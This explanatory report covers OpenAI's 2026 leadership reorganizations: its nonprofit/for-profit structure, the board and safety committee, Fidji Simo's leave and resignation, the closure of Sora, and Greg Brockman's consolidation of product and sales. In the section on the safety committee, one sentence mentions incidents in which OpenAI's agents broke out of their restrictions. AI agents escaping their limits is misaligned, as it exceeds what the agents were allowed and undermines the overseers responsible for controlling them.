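# OpenAI's leadership reorganizations and reported executive rivalries in 2026

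## OpenAI's structure and leadership at the start of 2026

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. A group that included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk started it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2026 it was among the most valuable private companies in the world and was preparing an initial public offering (IPO). Its management changed repeatedly that year as executives took over one another's duties and more than a dozen senior people left. Most of the business ended up under Brockman, the company's president.

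OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and employers, and has begun selling advertising in the chatbot. It also sells Codex, an agent that writes and edits software, and charges developers for access to its models. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited a Financial Times report that annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of September 2026, 77% more than a year earlier, and that sales to businesses had more than doubled.

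ChatGPT's user growth stalled in late 2025 and OpenAI missed an internal revenue target, according to 赵 in *OpenAI“二号人物”离职，上市前夕再失大将*, a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI also trailed Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in sales to businesses. Brockman acknowledged in November that the first half of 2026 had been slow, as Deutscher noted.

### The Foundation and the business it controls

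The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group is the for-profit company that runs the business and would sell shares in an IPO. They took their present form on October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor (2025), the board chair, announced the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone* and stressed that the nonprofit remained in control. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That purpose, which the Foundation shares, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, benefits all of humanity.

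According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. An outside investor could in principle buy a larger stake than the Foundation's and still have no power to choose the board.

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and Microsoft's at about $135 billion, which put the whole company at around $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times account of the Foundation's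 tax filing for the end of 2025, which lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. These holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, though it could spend very little of that immediately.

The October 2025 percentages have almost certainly changed, though OpenAI's own page still gave them in the middle of 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round announced in March 2026, and it called Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank its anchor investors. New shares reduce the stake of any existing holder who does not buy enough of them. The firmest newer figure is for SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which paid in $30 billion in three equal installments between April and October 2026. That brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Sina's report on SoftBank's results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元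 持股比例约13%* (2026). In November unnamed sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI had raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### The board and its safety committee

At the start of 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. Bret Taylor chaired the board. The other independent members were Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman, and Altman, the chief executive, held the eighth seat. All of them except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, whose meetings he attended as a non-voting observer.

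So the people who could dismiss the company's directors were, with one exception, those same directors. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nobody could point to a case of the nonprofit imposing its values on the business. The nonprofit's legal power is real, but the overlap makes it harder to see who would use that power against the company's management.

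Delaware's attorney general required OpenAI to partly separate its two boards. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be off the OpenAI Group board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The first new appointments of 2026 did not help meet this condition, because David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July, as the OpenAI Foundation announced.

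Paul Christiano followed on September 9. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI testing. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Christiano joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano a Foundation seat and only observer status at OpenAI Group. The Foundation's account is more reliable because the Foundation made the appointment. It also fits the Delaware condition, since Christiano and Kolter would be two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. If nobody left in the meantime, the Foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

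The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation but covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In late 2025 it had four members, including Nakasone, a retired general who once ran US Cyber Command. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Delaware's attorney general described the committee as having the power "to oversee and review" the company's technology development and to stop the release of a new product. Kolter also has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information its board receives about AI safety decisions. He told a reporter that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing authority (Fortune, 2025).

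Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This duty is much stricter than in an ordinary public benefit corporation, where directors balance the two. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won and considers this one the most important. The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety decisions. Whether to release a dangerous model plainly counts, but it is less clear that moving a safety team under a different executive does.

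Outsiders can see little of how the committee uses its authority. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee has the final say on model releases. Yet Kolter had not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

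### Altman's removal and return in 2023

Most of this board, and much of the management below it, dates from after November 2023, when an earlier board fired Altman. The directors had come to distrust him over several episodes, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In one, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, compiled memos with help from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose later investigation is covered in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), described the staff memos they obtained as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and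 manipulations". The board voted to fire Altman on November 16, made Murati interim chief executive and refused to explain publicly beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all employees, eventually including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit, and Altman returned in less than five days. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024, when Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo also became directors (OpenAI, 2024). Murati and Sutskever later left the company.

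### The executive team in January 2026

OpenAI does not publish an organization chart. In the table below, "Not confirmed" marks a date or a superior that remains uncertain.

| Name | Role in January 2026 | Joined | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | 2015 (co-founder) | Board of OpenAI Group |
| Greg Brockman | President | 2015 (co-founder) | Altman |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of applications | August 2025 | Altman |
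| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | 2018 | Simo |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer | 2024 | Simo |
| Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer | 2021 | Not confirmed |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | December 2025 | Simo (probable) |
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer | 2018 | Altman |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | 2017 | Altman |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
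| Peter Hoeschele | Head of the Stargate data center program | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Sachin Katti | Head of compute infrastructure | November 2025 | Not confirmed |

The best evidence on who reported to whom concerns Simo. According to a July 2026 account by 赵, Altman personally chose Simo to run products and business and handed over many management duties, including direct charge of the finance and revenue chiefs. Dresser had been at the company only a few weeks in January, so Dresser may have begun reporting to Simo slightly later than the table implies. The reporting lines for Lightcap, Chen and Pachocki follow from the broader division of work at the time of Simo's hiring, when Altman kept research, computing capacity and safety and gave up most of the rest.

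Because of this division of responsibilities, the press described Simo as OpenAI's number two, although this was never a formal post and Brockman had the grander title and ten years' seniority. The people responsible for selling the company's products and managing its money reported to Simo, while Altman concentrated on the technical side. Simo had also been chief executive of the grocery delivery firm Instacart, and had spent more than a year on OpenAI's board, helping to supervise Altman, before going to work for him. According to 赵, many expected Simo's role to grow after the IPO, perhaps to the point of running the company day to day. In January 2026 Simo's division was still called "applications". It became "AGI deployment" later in the year.

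### Reorganizations, departures and how they become known

A reorganization changes who runs a part of the company, or to whom its head reports, beyond the replacement of one person by another. For example, if a finance chief starts reporting to the president instead of the chief executive, that is a reorganization even though nobody has left, because the president has gained power over the company's money. If the finance chief quits and a successor takes the same job under the same boss, the structure hasn't changed. Simo's exit in July 2026 was both a departure and a reorganization, because three executives divided the job and Dresser began to report to Brockman.

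OpenAI announces changes to its board but mostly does not announce changes lower down. While it remains private, it has no general duty to disclose who reports to whom. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in "corporate governance", but that term usually covers boards, charters and voting rights, and probably does not include a chief executive moving a division from one manager to another.

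Outsiders therefore rely largely on staff memos that reporters have seen, executives' social media posts, and anonymous sources. Coverage of Simo's exit, for example, drew on her message to employees, her post on X the same day, and details the Wall Street Journal got from people it did not name.

A memo is good evidence of what management told its staff, and usually of the new reporting lines, since employees have to work under them. It is weaker evidence of motive, because its author has a strong incentive to present the change as orderly. Signed posts have the same weakness, but anyone can read their full wording. Unnamed sources are often the only way to learn about the disagreements behind a decision. However, they may have taken part in those disagreements, and readers cannot judge how close they were to the events or what they stood to gain by talking.

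## January to April 2026: projects cut and three senior roles changed

On April 3, 2026, Simo told OpenAI's staff in a memo that she was going on medical leave and that Lightcap and the marketing chief, Kate Rouch, were giving up their posts. OpenAI's management had already been changing for about ten weeks, though press coverage that month centered on the memo. The company had given each main product its own manager, decided to close its video app Sora, and put Brockman in temporary charge of a product overhaul, so part of what the memo announced had begun before anyone went on leave.

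### January: a manager for each product

In mid-January OpenAI hired three people from Thinking Machines Lab, the startup that Murati leads. One of them, Barret Zoph, would report directly to Simo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Zoph had first joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in late 2024.

About a week later, Simo announced a reorganization in a memo seen by The Information. Goldman (2026) summarized it on January 22 in *OpenAI’s former head of sales is entering VC*. ChatGPT, Codex, advertising and enterprise (products for companies and other organizations) would each have a general manager, which was meant to bring research, product and engineering closer together. Zoph took charge of the push to sell to businesses, and Vijaye Raji, the chief technology officer of applications, took advertising.

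Under the same memo, Lightcap stopped leading product and engineering for enterprise customers but continued to run OpenAI's commercial functions. In March 2025, OpenAI had put him in charge of its business and day-to-day operations, including strategy, key partnerships and infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). Simo's arrival that August placed another executive between him and Altman.

### March: "side quests" and a single app

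In March Simo told a staff meeting that OpenAI was spreading itself too thin. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, in remarks seen by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. She wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, particularly for business customers. The Journal published its story on March 16, and Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* placed her remarks in the previous week, so she probably spoke between March 9 and 13.

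The Journal's examples of OpenAI's sprawl included Sora and the Atlas web browser, both launched in 2025. According to *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026), Simo told staff that she and other leaders, including Altman and research chief Chen, were deciding which areas to give less priority, and that employees would hear more within weeks. OpenAI declined to comment at the time.

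On March 19 the company confirmed a second Journal report. OpenAI would merge ChatGPT, Codex and its browser into one desktop program, which executives called a "superapp". Simo wrote to employees that too many separate apps had slowed the company down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. On X she argued that companies need periods of both exploration and refocusing, and that OpenAI should put more into bets that had started to work, such as Codex.

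Accounts differ on who would run this project. TechSpot (2026), citing the Journal, reported that Simo would lead the superapp with Brockman assisting. Méndez and Dey of Reuters quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Brockman would temporarily oversee the product overhaul "and associated organisational changes", while Simo would lead the sales team as it prepared to market the app. The Reuters account is probably more accurate because it relies on the company's own statement. If so, Brockman took over an important part of Simo's product work two weeks before her leave.

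The arrangement also left four executives with some responsibility for sales. Zoph led the push to sell to businesses, Lightcap ran commercial functions, Dresser was chief revenue officer, and Simo now led the sales team for the new app. The reports do not explain how they divided the work.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24 that it would discontinue Sora, which turned written descriptions into video. It had released Sora as a standalone app in September 2025, with a feed for sharing videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to TechCrunch figures in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

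Sora also used a lot of computing power. Executives had debated its future for some time, and a person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that it left other teams with less capacity (*OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora*, 2026). The Information reported that employees had complained about the same problem. TechCrunch's *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* reported that the app was losing an estimated $1 million a day in computing costs.

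The debate had been long, but many of the people affected by the decision had almost no warning. Disney had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On the evening of March 23, staff from both companies met about a Sora project. Disney's team learned 30 minutes after the meeting that OpenAI was dropping the tool, according to one unnamed person, who described it to Reuters as "a big rug-pull." Some of Sora's staff found out the next morning, a day after OpenAI had published a post about Sora's safety standards. The Disney deal had never closed, and no money had changed hands. Disney said publicly that it respected OpenAI's decision.

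The shutdown took six months. Access through the app and website was to end on April 26, and access for developers' own programs on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI also abandoned plans for video generation inside ChatGPT, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. Sora's team shifted its research to robotics and world models, which are systems that learn to simulate physical surroundings.

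On the day of the announcement, Altman also told staff that OpenAI had finished the first stage of developing its next major model, code-named Spud, and that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. He said he would focus on supply chains, raising capital and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale".

OpenAI renamed Simo's division at about the same time. On March 25, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reported that her product organization was becoming "AGI Deployment", and Reuters reported that her title had changed from chief executive of applications to chief executive of AGI deployment. When OpenAI announced her hiring, Altman had described research, compute and applications as the company's three parts, the last of which was now named after the company's overall goal. Reuters connected the change to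 the superapp and to a stronger focus on building AGI. The new name did not by itself move any duties, so it was not a reorganization.

Simo already oversaw more than half of OpenAI's workforce, according to Fortune (2026). *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) lists some of what she had overseen in less than a year: advertising in ChatGPT, a health product, work on the superapp and the purchase of TBPN, an online technology talk show.

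### The April 3 memo

Simo sent her memo on a Friday, during a company break. *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026) includes the full text. The memo covered Lightcap first, then Rouch, then Simo herself.

Lightcap gave up his job as chief operating officer for a role "focused on special projects", reporting to Altman. Simo wrote in her memo that this was Lightcap's decision and that he had been the company's "go-to for complex deals and investments". Forlini (2026) later wrote in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that Lightcap "still" reported to Altman in the new job, which suggests that he had reported to Altman before. The memo suggests otherwise, because Simo announced the move as a change within her own division.

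His main project was a planned joint venture with private equity firms, which the memo called DeployCo. Private equity firms buy and manage other companies, so a deal with one can bring an AI developer many business customers at once. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* named TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital as likely partners and said the venture had $10 billion in funding. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* instead gave $10 billion as the venture's reported valuation before new investment, which is more plausible because the venture was still only a possibility.

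Dresser remained chief revenue officer and received most of Lightcap's former duties. OpenAI's work with governments and OpenAI for Countries, its program of national partnerships, went instead to the strategy organization under Kwon. Simo described Dresser as the right person to lead "all of our commercial teams", which settled at least part of the overlap in sales. Simo also wrote that Dresser would now report directly to her. If that was new, Dresser had probably reported to Lightcap, not Simo, since joining in December.

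Rouch stepped down as chief marketing officer to focus on her recovery from breast cancer, which was diagnosed shortly before she started the job. "You can't outwork your body," she wrote on LinkedIn. She was not leaving OpenAI altogether and hoped to return in a narrower role when her health allowed. Gary Briggs, a former marketing chief of Meta who had covered for Rouch during an earlier leave, took over until OpenAI could hire a successor. Briggs reported to Kwon, and the two were to lead the search with Rouch's help. Hannah Wong, the chief communications officer, had left in January, so OpenAI lost its heads of communications and marketing within about three months.

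Simo announced her own leave last. She has a neuroimmune condition, postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), and wrote that she had relapsed a few weeks before starting at OpenAI. She had put off tests and new treatments to avoid missing work, and now needed to try them. She expected to be away for "the next several weeks". Brockman would handle product while she was gone, and Kwon, Friar and Dresser would look after the business side.

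The table shows how the main duties moved between the start of January and April 3. The last column shows how long each arrangement was supposed to last.

| Duty | Start of January | After April 3 | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, including the superapp | Simo | Brockman | Simo's leave |
| Enterprise product and engineering | Lightcap | Zoph (probable) | Open-ended, from January |
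| Commercial teams | Lightcap | Dresser | Open-ended |
| Government work and OpenAI for Countries | Lightcap | Kwon | Open-ended |
| Complex deals, including the joint venture | Lightcap, under Simo | Lightcap, under Altman | Open-ended |
| Marketing | Rouch | Briggs, under Kwon | Until a permanent hire |
| Other business operations | Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser | Simo's leave |

Brockman and Dresser gained the most. Kwon's gains drew less attention, but in a single day he took on government work, marketing and part of the remaining business operations. Lightcap's role shrank the most. He no longer ran any of the large teams he had built, although he again reported directly to the chief executive.

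Simo did not name an acting head of her division. Friar had reported to her since August 2025 (Nusca, 2026, *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team*), and Dresser was supposed to start reporting to her just as her leave began. During the leave both presumably reported to Altman, though the memo did not specify this. Simo's job had largely been meant to combine responsibility for the products and the business of selling them, and nobody below Altman was now responsible for both.

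OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told The Verge that the company had "a strong leadership team" and could keep executing "with continuity and momentum". Her statement did not cover the new reporting lines.

### Three exits on April 17

Two weeks later Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan announced on the same Friday that they were leaving.

Weil had been OpenAI's chief product officer before founding OpenAI for Science, a group that built tools for researchers. He wrote that it was his last day, "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". The group also made Prism, a writing and research workspace for scientists that OpenAI had launched only in January. OpenAI closed Prism as a separate product and moved its team of roughly ten people to Codex, under Thibault Sottiaux. It aimed to build Prism's features into the Codex desktop app. A spokesperson confirmed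 this to WIRED (*OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*). The company told Quartz (2026) that it wanted the science work to be done within the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure.

OpenAI for Science had existed formally for about six months. Weil deleted an early post claiming that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, after the mathematician who runs a website about those problems disputed it. The group was still producing work when OpenAI broke it up. It had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, the day before Weil left.

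Peebles, who led Sora, left a little over three weeks after OpenAI cut the product. The company had already reassigned his team to robotics and world simulation. In his farewell post, he thanked Altman, Chen, Pachocki and others for the research environment they had created. He also argued that work like Sora needs room away from a company's main plan, and that a lab can do well over many years only by "cultivating entropy".

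Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications and ran the engineering team behind the service that lets developers use OpenAI's models. He said he wanted to take care of his parents before deciding what to do next. The Decoder treated his exit as separate from the other two, which it linked to the restructuring. That seems right, since OpenAI had closed or broken up what Weil and Peebles ran, while developer services remained part of its core business. It is unclear who took over Narayanan's engineers.

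### Brockman's and Altman's explanation

Brockman gave the fullest public defense of the cuts soon after the Sora decision, in an interview with Kantrowitz titled *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant that knows its user well and AI that can carry out difficult tasks on its own. OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for those two, he said, so everything else had to compete for what was left.

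He also gave a technical reason for cutting Sora. OpenAI's main GPT models, which power ChatGPT and Codex, and its video models use different designs, so progress on one does not carry over easily to the other. Maintaining both would mean paying for two lines of research. OpenAI kept image generation because it had built it on the GPT design. The reasoning for the superapp was similar. OpenAI had developed several versions of the software that connects a model to files, websites and other tools, and Brockman wanted one version that every product could share.

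Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating so heavily on one kind of model. "Absolutely, yes," Brockman answered, but he thought a company in this field had to make a bet. "The sum of random vectors is zero," he said, meaning that efforts in different directions cancel out. In his farewell post, Peebles took nearly the opposite view of how a laboratory makes progress. Their disagreement is partly about time, since Brockman was deciding how to use scarce computing power that year, while Peebles was writing about what keeps a laboratory productive over the long term, when nobody knows which side project will matter.

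Altman and Brockman appeared together on the Core Memory podcast on April 21. The episode summary, *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (Core Memory, 2026), lists the restructuring and the reasons for ending Sora among the topics, and names a social network as another abandoned project. Altman had already told staff in March that his role in the new division of work was to raise money and build data centers.

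The shortage of computing power is a credible reason for closing Sora. Brockman said it on the record, and it matches both the employees' complaints and what an unnamed source told Reuters. It explains the whole refocusing less fully. Sora's falling downloads and heavy losses would have made it likely to be cut even if its design had matched ChatGPT's. Simo had also told staff to focus on productivity "on the business front", and the January push into enterprise, Dresser's larger job and the private equity venture all served business customers. This weakens Brockman's claim that OpenAI was not simply moving from consumers to businesses. His claim that the superapp was meant for both groups is better supported.

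### Illness and choice

Two of the three role changes on April 3 were due to illness, so OpenAI did not choose when those jobs would need covering. Simo and Rouch described their reasons themselves, and Hinchliffe observed that both shared more than executives usually do.

Altman could have appointed one person to run Simo's division for several weeks, but OpenAI divided her duties among four executives and placed marketing under Kwon. Brockman's recent experience did not make him the obvious person to run product. He told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing systems used to train models. But he was already responsible for the superapp overhaul, and he was a co-founder with more seniority than anyone except Altman.

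Lightcap's move was a choice, but it is unclear who made it. Nobody attributed it to health. Simo wrote that Lightcap had "decided" to make the change, but a manager writing to staff would probably use that word whether or not the decision was his. The move further narrowed his job, which had been shrinking since at least January. It also gave him work he was known for and a superior he had worked with since 2018, so he may well have wanted it. In August he announced that he was leaving the company. Simo expected to supervise Dresser after coming back, so the swap between Lightcap and Dresser was not a stopgap for Simo's absence.

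The closure of Sora, the January reorganization and the breakup of OpenAI for Science were business decisions, and OpenAI described them that way. Narayanan said he left for family reasons.

OpenAI put Brockman in charge of its product overhaul on March 19 to simplify its apps, and his role expanded to all of product on April 3 because Simo was ill. Both assignments were meant to be temporary, but Simo never returned to the job and resigned in July.

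## May to July 2026: product leadership passes from Fidji Simo to Greg Brockman

On May 15, six weeks after Simo went on leave, Brockman went from temporary to official head of OpenAI's products. In a memo to staff, he set out a new product organization under his leadership and wrote that the company would merge ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI still expected Simo to return, but on July 9 she announced that she would not come back full time, and Brockman also gained authority over sales.

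### The four units in the May 15 memo

Brockman announced this change in a memo seen by reporters at The Verge and WIRED. Simo had announced the January and April changes herself, also in memos. The new organization had four units. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, it included ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which outside developers use to access OpenAI's models.

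Sottiaux, who had led engineering for Codex and had led the Prism team since April, became head of core product and platform. The unit builds the software that consumers, businesses and developers all use. It was also responsible for the superapp that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. Since the unit covered developers, Sottiaux probably also took over the engineers Narayanan had led until April.

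Ashley Alexander, a former Instagram vice president who had most recently run OpenAI's health products, took charge of consumer products. Hayden Field, who covers OpenAI for The Verge, later listed health, shopping, personal finance and ChatGPT itself as parts of the consumer business in the site's interview *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*. Alexander's role therefore overlapped with that of Sottiaux, who was building the app that would contain ChatGPT. Most likely, Sottiaux's engineers built the shared app and Alexander's unit developed its features for ordinary users.

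Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT while it grew to more than 900 million weekly users, moved to products for businesses and for what The Next Web calls "critical industries". Turley left OpenAI's best-known product, but Simo had told staff in March to concentrate on business customers, so it is hard to call the move either a promotion or a demotion. Turley's new role also overlapped with that of Zoph, who had led the push to sell to businesses since January. The Next Web does not mention Zoph in its account of the new structure.

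Raji, who already ran advertising, took over the fourth unit, which covered infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth, according to the news digest TokenFeed. "Infrastructure" probably means the systems that OpenAI's products run on. Brockman kept responsibility for the much larger AI infrastructure program, including the Stargate data centers.

Brockman's new structure partly reversed the one Simo had introduced four months earlier, in January, when she gave ChatGPT and Codex separate general managers. He put engineering for both products under one person and assigned the other units to executives responsible for a type of customer or a shared service.

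### The case for merging ChatGPT and Codex

Brockman said the reason was OpenAI's product strategy for the year, which was to go "all-in" on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He wrote that the company would "invest in a single agentic platform", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026), and merge ChatGPT and Codex into one product "for all". In another passage, which WIRED obtained, he wrote that the aim was "to win across both consumer and enterprise".

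In March OpenAI had decided to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into a single app, and in May it merged the teams that made them. It planned to expand Codex first, to handle office work as well as coding, and then add ChatGPT and Atlas. Codex was therefore the base of the new product, which helps explain why Codex's engineering lead, rather than the head of ChatGPT, got the core unit.

The argument for merging the teams was that a chatbot that can complete tasks and a coding agent that can handle documents and email end up doing much the same work. Brockman had already argued that OpenAI's products should share their underlying software, and the merger extended that reasoning to the people who built them. But a single team has to serve people with very different needs. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has little use for programming tools, and OpenAI risked making its most popular product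 more complicated for most of its users.

OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Cursor, a rival coding tool, had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue, and Anthropic's Claude Code was gaining business customers. The Next Web cited figures from the measurement firm SimilarWeb showing that ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in twelve months, while Google Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%. Web traffic excludes use through phone apps, and a smaller share of a growing market can still mean more users. Still, the drop was large enough to worry a company whose main advantage was ChatGPT's popularity.

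The Decoder and The Next Web both connected the reorganization to the planned IPO. The Next Web argued that investors would find one platform easier to understand than a collection of apps with separate teams and prices. This is plausible, but the passages quoted from Brockman's memo are about agents and customers, not the IPO. The plan also fits a change of direction that was under way by December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to refocus on ChatGPT. OpenAI had since shelved a planned adult mode for the chatbot after objections from employees, advisers and investors.

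### What Simo would have returned to

OpenAI told TechCrunch in May that Simo had worked with Brockman on the changes and that it expected her to return, but it gave no date. It is unclear whether she did this work before or during her leave, though some of it could have come before, since Brockman's March assignment already included organizational changes connected with the superapp.

The company's two statements are hard to reconcile. Simo had kept the title of chief executive of AGI deployment, and product was the larger part of that job. If Brockman now led product permanently, Simo would have returned either to a smaller job or to supervising a co-founder who had just rebuilt her division. OpenAI could also have reversed the change. The word "permanently" is The Next Web's, while The Verge called Brockman the "official" lead, which would have left more room for Simo to take product back.

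The reorganization would have been much harder to reverse than Brockman's appointment. By the time Simo could return, Sottiaux, Alexander and Turley would have been in their new jobs for weeks or months, and the ChatGPT and Codex teams would have been working as a single team. In May, OpenAI may well have hoped she would return, but it was no longer holding her old job open as she had left it.

### Simo's resignation on July 9

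Simo told employees in a note on Thursday, July 9, that she was leaving her full-time role to become a part-time adviser. In a longer post on X, she wrote that she had gone on leave three months earlier after "a severe exacerbation" of an illness she had lived with for seven years, and had since learned that recovery would take much longer than she had expected.

Simo presented the decision as overdue. Mark Zuckerberg had offered her a year off when she worked at Facebook, about two years into her illness. She refused at once, although he advised her to think of the long term. "I wish I had listened," she wrote, in a passage that Hiru News reproduced. She thanked Altman, Brockman and the board for their support during her leave. Altman replied on X that he was "really sad about this".

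There is no good reason to doubt that explanation. Simo had spoken publicly about her condition since before she joined OpenAI, as Axios noted in April, and her July account matches what she told staff when her leave began. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* found no indication of a dispute. Her health does not, however, explain how OpenAI chose to divide her work.

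Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal both reported, from internal messages, that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would share Simo's product and business duties. Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report in *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026), but said it could not immediately verify the report and that OpenAI had not immediately responded. According to 赵's summary, the Journal attributed the three-way split to Simo's letter to staff and added that Dresser, the chief revenue officer, would now report to Brockman.

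Accounts differ on how much of Simo's role went to Brockman, Kwon and Friar. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, wrote that much of it went to Brockman and Kwon, while Friar, who was busy preparing the IPO, took on some responsibilities. The Next Web wrote that Brockman already had product and that Friar and Kwon would absorb the rest. The Next Web's version understates Brockman's gain because it leaves out Dresser, who had led all of OpenAI's commercial teams since April. Supervising her also meant supervising sales. None of these accounts lists which remaining duties went to Kwon and which to Friar. Both had been helping to cover business operations since April, so much of the July division probably made that arrangement permanent.

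Simo had made Dresser a direct report just before going on leave. In August, Brockman told Dresser that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

OpenAI introduced the superapp on the day Simo resigned. It included an agent, ChatGPT Work, meant to give office workers the abilities of a coding tool at a lower cost. Simo had made the app a priority in March, and Brockman's organization had finished it.

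### The division's record under Simo

Simo ran the division for about eight months, from August 2025 until her leave. It introduced advertising in ChatGPT, began work on the superapp, and produced ChatGPT Health, which offered a more secure setting for medical questions. Hinchliffe thought Simo's own illness had probably influenced her decision to prioritize health.

The host of The Verge's interview described Simo's hiring as part of a bet that ChatGPT could become a mass consumer product paid for by advertising, in competition with Google. Altman had recently acknowledged on a podcast that Google's search box was a model for ChatGPT. The host thought OpenAI's emphasis had moved to Codex and business customers by August. Field agreed that some of the consumer plan had "fallen by the wayside", but pointed out that Simo had told staff to stop pursuing side quests. Field also described a partial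 return to consumers before the IPO, because OpenAI's advisers wanted the company to look different from Anthropic.

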